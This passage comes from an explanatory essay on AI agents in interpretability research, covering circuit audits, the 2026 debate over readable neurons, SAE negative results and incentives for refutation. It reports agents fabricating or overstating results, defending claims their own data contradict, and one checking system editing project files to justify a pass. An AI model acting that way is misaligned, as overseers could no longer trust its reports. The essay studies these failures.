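Haklay and colleagues studied the same problem with attention heads and other components instead of latents. They took six circuits of 8 to 64 components from earlier papers. In the best-known task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Two of the six circuits perform this task, each in a different model. The other four complete acronyms, compare numbers, track colored objects, and track which box contains which item.

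Their agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.1, examines one component at a time. It can check which words an attention head attends to, read the model's top prediction for the next word at each layer, and replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence. In each round it proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

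The agent agreed with the published descriptions fairly often, but no more often than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and couldn't run its own experiments. Still, the agent used its experiments to try new kinds of sentences and refine its hypotheses, and the results sometimes cast doubt on a published description.

One such case is the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M. The agent raised the doubt, and people then ran a larger test and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of 150 passages. The description is incomplete rather than baseless, since an arbitrary earlier token would receive the most attention far less often. The passages also came from general text, whereas the original description concerned one task. In the circuit that tracks boxes, the agent and the simpler system both identified several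 heads that didn't consistently do what the original paper described.

Agreement with the published answers is also weak evidence because Claude had memorized some of them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory, though it hadn't mentioned recognizing the task during its investigations and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms. The agent's disagreements with the literature are more informative. Remembering a paper should bias the agent towards the paper's conclusions, so memory is unlikely to explain its doubts about published heads.

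To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results by mixing them with a shuffled copy:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude were only reciting the paper, its accuracy should have barely changed at any α, so it was relying on the evidence to a large extent. The stability at lower levels could reflect memory, but it could also mean that the pattern was still visible through the noise. Suppose the real result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. At α = 0.5, "Mary" and the random word both have a probability of about 0.45. An agent that looks at ten sentences can still see the pattern, because the correct name will have a high probability every time while the random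 word will usually differ from one sentence to the next.

Haklay and colleagues also turned their swapping check into a score for groups of attention heads. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what information it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's predictions:

distance = ½ (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

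JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its own group and far from those in the next nearest group. If a head's average distances to these two groups are a and b, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, a head at an average distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.3 from the next scores 0.33.

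Across the five circuits scored this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's best of fifteen attempts beat the published grouping for three circuits, although choosing the best attempt favours the agent. In four circuits, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the published ones. The exception was the Pythia-160M circuit, which contains the doubtful "previous-token" head. That may be a coincidence, because one head is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

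Agents could use the swap score to challenge published groupings of heads. But the score doesn't test whether the words used to describe a group are right, and using it assumes that heads are sensible things to group. Low scores for every grouping might be evidence against that assumption, though they might also mean that the distance is a poor measure.

### From labels to dictionaries

Sorted by the kind of error they reached, the main results are as follows:

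| Refuted claim | Level reached | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Over-broad labels (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi) | Label | The method for finding close negatives |
| Latents that represent reasoning (Ma and colleagues) | Label, with a theory that suggests a problem in the dictionary | The theory, definition, texts and thresholds |
| A latent for "technology and troubleshooting" (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | Label | The seven measures and the dictionary |
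| A latent that detects the letters "cat" (Tan and colleagues) | Label | The concept and the dictionary |
| A head that attends to the previous token (Haklay and colleagues) | Component description | The circuit and the test on 150 passages |

None of these results shows that a dictionary is faulty, let alone that the ontology is. The lack of such a result is weak evidence about what agents can do, because in every case the system received a fixed set of units and could not train others.

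Agents can probably already detect some dictionary artifacts. The first sign of absorption is a latent that stays inactive on a text where it should be active, and agents come across such gaps without investigating them. In one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted the same latent for Portuguese, although it was inactive on a Portuguese sentence about children who kept playing in the rain. An agent could have looked for another latent that was active on that sentence and tested whether it carried the missing information, as Chanin and colleagues did for the word "short". This requires only a linear probe for Portuguese and the tools that agents already use to read and change activations. The gap might have a more ordinary cause, such as a poor choice of latent, but the agent would still be testing the dictionary rather than the label.

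To test the choice of basic unit, an agent would have to repeat the same investigation with a different kind of unit. Of these systems, only Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's has worked with both latents and neurons, but in different networks, so its results can't show which unit describes a network better.

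## A test case: the 2026 claim that neurons were readable all along

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that a network's own neurons are its readable parts, and that researchers misread the evidence against this view. Cammarata helped produce that evidence. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made one polysemantic neuron famous, and started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons in 2023.

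If Cammarata is right, the field built dictionaries to untangle neurons that were already readable. That would be close to an ontology error, although a neuron is itself a direction in a layer's activations, so he is rejecting learned dictionaries more than directions in general. AI agents did some of the work, so the case offers some evidence about what they contribute when the basic unit is in question. The claim is far from settled. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and much of the debate has taken place in blog posts and the press.

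### The cat-and-car neuron

The famous neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and the 2020 paper presented it as mixing unrelated things. Cammarata went back to the same grid of images to look for one thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape in both the cats' pointed faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle.

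The new label predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A label invented only to cover cats and cars would probably not fit pool tables too.

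Cammarata originally wrote that this was *not* a cat and car neuron. Head Topics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. If only the shape matters, a paper dart should activate the neuron as strongly as an equally pointed cat. If the neuron also responds to other features of cats, the cat should activate it more strongly, and the old description was partly correct.

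The 2020 paper also described a circuit that seemed to show superposition. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread across several dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes how AI agents helped re-examine the circuit by tracing signals through it and switching parts off. The supposed dog neurons turned out to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. Researchers had identified them as dog neurons partly from synthetic images that an algorithm had adjusted to activate them as strongly as possible. Because the training set contained many more dogs than cars, the algorithm kept drifting towards dogs.

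Leiphone also describes a more direct test. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, removing neurons should produce more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with 10 neurons in one layer instead of 480. All ten were readable but responded to broader categories than before. One, for instance, responded to curves and rings in general, where the original network had used ten separate curve detectors.

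This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always cause mixing, but it may not be a hard test of superposition. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were usually absent, but most photographs contain curves somewhere. A layer that detects rarer features would be a better test.

### "iy", "diy", "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and learns to detect others during training, each related to something it already detects. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

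He found a similar explanation for a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as apparently random characters. Decoding the addresses revealed "pr" words, and so did translating the Bengali. Anyone could check this explanation by feeding the model Bengali words whose translations don't contain "pr". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage about this neuron in *I Can See Everything* (2026), a long review of the essay and the reactions to it.

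Recursive generalization can connect almost any two concepts. Leiphone describes a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If each concept has 20 plausible neighbours, four steps can reach up to 160,000 others. An explainer could therefore find a path from rapeseed to broccoli whether or not the network generalized that way.

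Training history can rule out many of these paths. Researchers can save copies of a network as it trains and see when each response appears. If the account is correct, "diy" should come before "do it yourself", and rapeseed before broccoli. Cammarata says that he has now watched neurons grow over training and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A useful next step would be for agents to write down the expected order for a few thousand neurons before anyone examines the saved copies.

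### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The essay's most quoted numbers come from audits of two language models. A "pole" is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations, since some neurons can have both.

| Model | What was examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
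| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The two GPT-2 figures are for the same network, so any difference must come from the tools, the explainers or the standard. The standard certainly changed. In 2023 the OpenAI project scored each label by how well it predicted a neuron's activations. The later audit tested whether the neuron has one main meaning, which is an easier standard to meet.

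Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation across 100 tokens is 10 on five about the *Titanic*, 4 on forty about the related subjects, and 0 on the rest. If a model reads the label "the *Titanic*" and predicts 10 for the first five tokens and 0 for the others, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.69. This is below the 0.8 that OpenAI highlighted in 2023, but an auditor could reasonably say that the neuron has one main function.

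The Qwen figure also comes from a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, and it counts poles instead of neurons, which makes each unit simpler. The V-shape neuron, for example, would have one pole for points and another for round shapes. An audit might count two jobs for the whole neuron but would count only one for each pole.

Mowshowitz warns readers not to treat the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks and on what counts as one thing. He says he included a rough number because early reviewers wanted one. For strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

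A random sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either side of 70 per cent. Two auditors with different ideas of "one meaning" could easily disagree by more than that, so sampling error is a minor issue by comparison. The simplest way to measure how much explanations have improved would be to write new labels for the same 500 neurons and score them by the 2023 method.

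### Five seconds of looking

A person came up with the V shape. According to Head Topics, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted it in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. The neuron had been a textbook example for six years by then, so a shortage of labour doesn't explain why people hadn't reinterpreted it sooner.

Earlier automation may have made the mistake harder to see, if it was one. In 2023, a large automated study used GPT-4 to label neurons, and the labels scored poorly. This could have meant that GPT-4 was a poor explainer, that the test was too strict, or that neurons were bad units. Many people chose the third explanation, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that the results hardened the belief that models cram unrelated ideas into one neuron.

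As with absorption, a person had to supply the explanation first. Agents contributed after the reinterpretation or alongside it. They traced and switched off parts of the car-and-dog circuit, and Cammarata worked with AI tools on the sample of GPT-2 neurons. He also wants agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people couldn't manage.

An agent might also have seen the V shape if anyone had asked. To test this, researchers could show the old grid of images to several models whose training ended before October 2026 and ask what the pictures have in common. If the models usually answered "a V shape", the obstacle was that nobody had asked again, and a lab could avoid that by routinely having new models re-examine old examples. If they answered "cats and cars", the case would be evidence for the amplification worry, because agents would have repeated the accepted description.

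### Objections and replies

People outside the field were more enthusiastic about the claim than interpretability researchers were. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), by the policy writer Dean Ball, is one of the friendlier responses, but even Ball cautions that Cammarata could be right about his finding and wrong about what it means.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His main complaint, according to IBTimes UK, is that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata partly answers this in the essay. He doesn't think much depends on where to draw the line around "one thing", and says the important question is *why* things share a neuron. This is fair as far as it goes, because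 if a neuron groups things because they're related, someone who understands the relation can predict what else will activate it, which is impossible with an arbitrary mixture. But the 90 per cent figure does depend on where the line is, and much of the public excitement was about that figure.

Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. Hindustan Times describes his example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless by itself but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it activates with a neuron for socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could check them all, and a plan would probably involve more than two neurons. Cammarata expects the problem to become easier as more neurons are explained, because each explanation limits what neighbouring neurons could be doing. That would help to catch wrong labels, but it's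 less clear that it would reveal an unexpected combination of correctly labelled neurons. He also calls his strongest claim, that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article, cites two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

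Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, even though they sound incompatible. Someone could know what nearly every neuron mainly responds to without knowing how the neurons work together, and so be unable to say how the model wrote a particular line of code.

### The companion paper

Potts's objection was easier to make in October, before Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as the last of five authors. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

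Tigges and colleagues first tested how much weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. A rare but dangerous behaviour could still depend on weak activations without this test revealing it, because the behaviour would contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

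They then classified neurons by their role in circuits as well as by the texts that activate them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

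Finally, research agents ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron. A separate model used the descriptions in three main tests:

- **Detection.** It predicted whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the activations of a neuron that had been switched off repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any substitute could have repaired.
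- **Writing.** It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest evidence of the three, because even an over-broad label can do well against random text. Simulation is harder to pass with a vague description, because the predicted activations have to work in place of the neuron's real ones inside the model. The writing test is also demanding, because a description that lists several loosely related subjects gives little idea of what the neuron responds to most.

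None of this establishes that neurons are better units than latents, which would take a direct comparison.

### Evidence from another group

Goodfire has a commercial stake in whether its approach works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held talks about buying the company or forming a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Results from outside Goodfire are therefore especially useful, and some appeared within six weeks of the essay.

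In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working with Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

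A person who saw only the inputs, password cracking and the Bible, would have called them an arbitrary mixture. The output shows what they have in common, which is something the neuron demonstrably does, so the explanation is more than a clever way of grouping texts. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

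That figure measures *simultaneous* contributions, so it isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's count of jobs. A neuron that contributed one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would still count as contributing one concept at a time. The architecture also guarantees some consistency, because a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. The finding is that this vector usually makes sense as one concept in context.

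A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons that seemed relevant to a task. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, selecting them by description should have worked much worse. Still, neurons could be useful without being the basic units of the network's computation.

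### Can a good explainer explain anything?

The case supports two different conclusions. One is that a researcher noticed that an accepted assumption was wrong, and agents made it possible to test the alternative on large models within months. The other is that explainers have become capable enough to find a unifying story for nearly any set of texts, so the 2026 audits measure the explainers' ingenuity. A model that can connect cats with diesel engines because both purr could presumably do the same for many real mixtures.

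Some evidence counts against the second conclusion. Cammarata still finds the deep layers of the original InceptionV1 messy when he retrains it, but he considers 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in a modernized architecture of the same size. Explainers who could make sense of anything would have found both versions readable. The rates for language models also vary, from about 70 per cent in GPT-2 XL to about 90 per cent in Qwen. These differences show only that the standard rejects some neurons. In SAE research, units with largely random directions have received label scores almost as high as those of trained units, so a high score for neurons needs to be compared with a similar baseline.

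A suitable control would ask the same agents to explain units that are mixtures by construction:

1. Pick two neurons at random from the same layer, scale them to the same typical strength, and add their activations together. The result responds to whatever activates either neuron.
2. Give agents an equal number of real neurons and artificial mixtures, without saying which are which or that any are artificial.
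3. Have the agents describe each unit and report how many main jobs it has.
4. Score the descriptions on new texts, including close negatives.

Mixing two neurons works better here than mixing hundreds. In a large random mixture, the most active neurons would dominate the top passages, which alone could make the unit look cleaner or messier than a single neuron. With two, the experimenter also knows roughly what the right answer is. A few pairs will be related by chance, but an agent that regularly reports one main job for these units is inventing connections.

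Let *q* be the share of true mixtures that agents wrongly describe as having one main job, and let *s* be the share of real neurons that truly have one. If agents always recognize a neuron with one job, the share they report is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

Suppose they report 90 per cent for real neurons. If *q* is 10 per cent, the true share is about 89 per cent, but if *q* is 80 per cent, the true share is 50 per cent. The same reported figure could therefore come from a network in which about 11 per cent of neurons are mixtures or one in which half are.

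Tigges and colleagues have run a related control. Their analysis of neurons' roles in circuits includes random-direction baselines, which help test whether neurons have fewer roles than arbitrary directions do. These baselines don't measure how often agents unify a mixture that they believe is a neuron. The paper's headline scores for agent-written descriptions, including the 95 and 73 per cent, are for real neurons alone, and neither Goodfire's nor Shone and Dunlap's summary of the results gives a value for *q*. Because agents already write the descriptions, estimating *q* would mostly mean rerunning the same pipeline on artificial units.

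## Incentives to explain rather than refute

A control with artificial mixtures would take little work, but somebody has to want the answer, and the same is true of most tests that could expose a bad dictionary. Agents make both testing and labelling less work, and whoever directs them decides how to divide their time. If nearly all of it goes into labelling, mistakes won't be found any sooner, however good the agents are at refutation.

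### The price of a refutation

Suppose that a labelling run yields an accepted label 70 per cent of the time, and a run that attempts a refutation yields a confirmed one 2 per cent of the time. If a label is worth L to whoever directs the agents and a refutation is worth R, the two kinds of run are equally attractive when

0.02R = 0.7L

The reward for a refutation therefore has to be 35 times the reward for a label. If it were only ten times as large, a labelling run would still earn three and a half times as much on average as a refutation run. Cheaper agents don't change the required ratio, because they reduce the cost of both kinds of run. Agents that were better at refutation would lower it, to seven if they succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

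Thirty-five labels cost about three cents at the price EleutherAI reported. A sound refutation of a popular dictionary is worth far more to the field, since it could save other groups months of work. But those groups get most of the benefit, and the person who ran the test gets only whatever credit the field gives for negative results.

The ratio matters less if a lab reserves a small share of its runs for refutation, regardless of the reward, and nobody can divert them to other work. Refutation then doesn't have to be as attractive as labelling. A lab that set aside 1 per cent of 10,000 runs would have a hundred tests, which would usually be enough to expose a flaw that each test had a 2 per cent chance of finding.

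### Researchers and companies with a stake

Published machine learning research is heavily skewed towards positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93 per cent claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), scientists seldom report negative results because journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them.

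SAE research has had the same problem with baselines. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether classifiers built from SAE latents beat simpler methods. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Someone with the same hope who hadn't searched as hard for a baseline would have published a positive result in good faith. The paper, which appeared in February 2025, described negative results about SAEs on practical tasks as surprisingly few.

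Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested more in SAEs than most. It had released Gemma Scope, and in an early progress update it listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published negative results and announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority.

The researchers looked for a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chat model. Their training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying). Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training set. A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on these unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one SAE latent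 couldn't fit the training set. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the original probe on those prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

Smith and colleagues then asked whether the comparison was fair, because they had not trained their dictionaries on real chat responses. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The check was sensible, but they made it because the first results disappointed them. When SAEs outperform a probe, researchers are less tempted to go back and improve the probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

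Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, but thought they were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. They did not settle whether the error lay in assuming that the network represents harmful intent as one basic concept, or in the SAE's failure to learn that concept.

This is good evidence that researchers can publish results against their own tools. It would be stronger if the two projects came from separate groups, but Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Credit for such work also varies. The DeepMind team posted its findings informally because it didn't think they suited a paper, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. By February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues could cite a growing number of negative results, so refuting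 claims about SAEs had become a reasonable way to get published.

Smith and colleagues had another motive that automation could weaken. They were deciding what to work on next, and learning that a method doesn't work can save a team months of its own time. When agents do the work for a few dollars an hour, continuing with a doubtful dictionary costs less, so the team has less reason to stop and check it.

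There is less evidence about companies. Goodfire has a commercial interest in its approach to neurons, but that doesn't show the interest has affected its results. DeepMind's willingness to criticize SAEs is an imperfect guide to how other companies would act, because the team gave its dictionaries away. A company selling a monitoring product built on one dictionary would have more to lose from a refutation.

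### Agents that have to answer

Even if nobody has a stake in the result, an agent may look for the wrong evidence. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "add two each time" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always be told that they fit. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule without going up by two.

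Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to language models in eleven configurations. In every configuration, the model tried more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that didn't, with between 0.14 and 0.72 non-fitting triples for each fitting one. Configurations that tried more non-fitting triples tended to find the rule more often. Two kinds of prompt from research on people helped. One asks for a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect. In the six configurations that reason at length before answering, average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent.

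An agent that labels latents faces a similar choice. Texts that fit the label can refute it if it is too broad, but will keep confirming it if it is too narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that testing a case that fits a hypothesis isn't always a sign of bias. Training also seems to reduce the habit. When they trained a small model on its own answers to the "opposites" prompt, it got better at a different discovery task and at correcting its mistakes in mathematics.

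The evidence from longer research tasks is less encouraging. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of the transcripts and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26 per cent. Ignoring evidence may sometimes have been harmless, since the rate was 82 per cent on tasks that mostly involve following a procedure, where there may be little to revise, and 60 per cent on tasks that require testing hypotheses. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

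Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found a related problem in newer models. They gave agents multiple-choice questions about cell biology, along with the data needed to answer them. Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, averaged 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent without it. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different answer, the Claude models followed the new evidence in only 61 per cent of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict.

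On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The agents then followed the reversed evidence 93 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent. They could already analyze the data, but their prior knowledge seems to have kept them from following it. Agents that study famous circuits are particularly at risk because they may remember the published descriptions. Researchers could renumber a model's attention heads before an agent sees them, although the agent might still recognize the circuit from the test sentences.

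The format of a task adds to the pressure. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence for the correct answer, the Claude models reported in 35 per cent of runs that the data couldn't settle the question. In 84 per cent of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that agents running in Claude Code received for unsupported answers, without reducing their accuracy on intact data. A "none" option in SAEScientist-Bench might work similarly, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because the insufficient-data option didn't help when the data pointed to a different answer.

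Some agents also exaggerate their results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, whose designers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases they inspected. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results, so exaggeration isn't inevitable.

An experiment by the physicist Steven Eulig (2026), in *Position*, suggests that agents may doubt other people's claims more readily than their own. Eulig had agents look for a way to tell muons from electrons by the timing of the light they produce in a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent found a method that seemed to work but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or didn't support. In five runs, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions. All five agents rejected it after checking the data, but one then defended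 its own method with three claims that its tables contradicted.

### Graders that expect a particular answer

Developers use scores to choose and train agents, so bad grading can teach agents to ignore evidence. Zhang and Li measured how often a run that followed the reversed data outscored one that didn't, counting ties as half. The rate was 11 per cent under the benchmark's official scoring and 12 per cent when the grader was a language model that also read a summary of each agent's analysis.

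The test's design partly caused those low figures, because Zhang and Li gave the graders the original answers without telling them that the data had changed. But interpretability researchers would be in the same position if they graded agents against a published description that was wrong. When Zhang and Li told the language model to judge whether an answer followed from the data, the figure rose above 70 per cent.

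Tests are also harder to grade than explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two people scored agents' work on circuits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on the quality of the descriptions and 0.46 on whether the agent's plan for validating its explanation was sound. Developers need consistent scores, so they have a legitimate reason to reward agents for descriptions and leave out the quality of the tests. Agents trained that way would get better at explaining but not at refuting.

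### Agents assigned to find faults

These pressures may be weaker when the only task is to find faults. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system for checking interpretability research. They collected 30 projects, each with a written report, code and data. Agents had tried to replicate known results in ten and explored open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm, in another ten. People had written the remaining ten.

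MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the results, and does the code carry out the stated plan?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and can an agent that hasn't seen the report obtain the same results?
- **Generalizability.** Does the finding hold for another model or for new data?

Three of the researchers checked the same projects with the same list, one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human's. A person took 2.2 hours on average.

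Some of the faults were serious. One agent tried to replicate the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another identified a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Over 90 per cent of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is less alarming than it sounds because other failures were minor, such as coding errors that the agent later corrected.

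The total of 118 may overstate how well MechEvalAgent performs. Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. If each run independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing an item, at least one of the three would do so about 14 per cent of the time. The human checkers rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also co-written the paper. In early tests, the system sometimes made the opposite error and edited a project's files to justify a pass.

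The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both people and agents missed. If all the failures were real and the two searches were independent, the total would be about 87 × 118 / 67 = 153, or 15 more than the 138 they found together. The true number is probably higher, because people and agents used the same checklist and would tend to notice the same obvious problems. The checklist also doesn't cover whether attention heads, neurons or latents were the right units to study, so a project could pass every check while describing a dictionary artifact. Still, the study shows that agents can find many faults in interpretability research when someone assigns them to look.

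### Paying for refutations

A lab could create a separate team whose income depends on refutations, but this would replace the team's interest in protecting a dictionary with an interest in condemning it. When real flaws are hard to find, false alarms can easily outnumber true refutations, and a team paid for every report would profit from both. It could earn more by rerunning a test until the dictionary failed, attacking ambiguous labels, or checking work without running the code. When Bai and colleagues stopped their system from executing anything, it gave too many projects a failing verdict.

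A paid team would also have no reason to test fairly the method it was trying to refute. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a deepfake detector that seemed to underperform until the researchers changed how they trained it. The DeepMind team similarly halved its SAEs' disadvantage by training them on chat data. A team that earned money from the larger gap might never have tried different training data.

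A deposit would discourage weak reports. Suppose the team receives 35 units if an independent repeat confirms a refutation and loses 2 units if it doesn't. If repeats confirm 80 per cent of true refutations and 5 per cent of false ones, the average earnings are:

- true refutation: 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 2 = 27.6 units
- false refutation: 0.05 × 35 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.15 units

False reports no longer bring a net gain. But if the repeats share a software bug that confirms half of the false reports, each false report earns 16.5 units on average, so someone other than the team has to design them. Authors should also be able to reply. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) proposes a system in which authors can correct their code or explain what the checking agent misunderstood, and human reviewers decide whether to close the issue.

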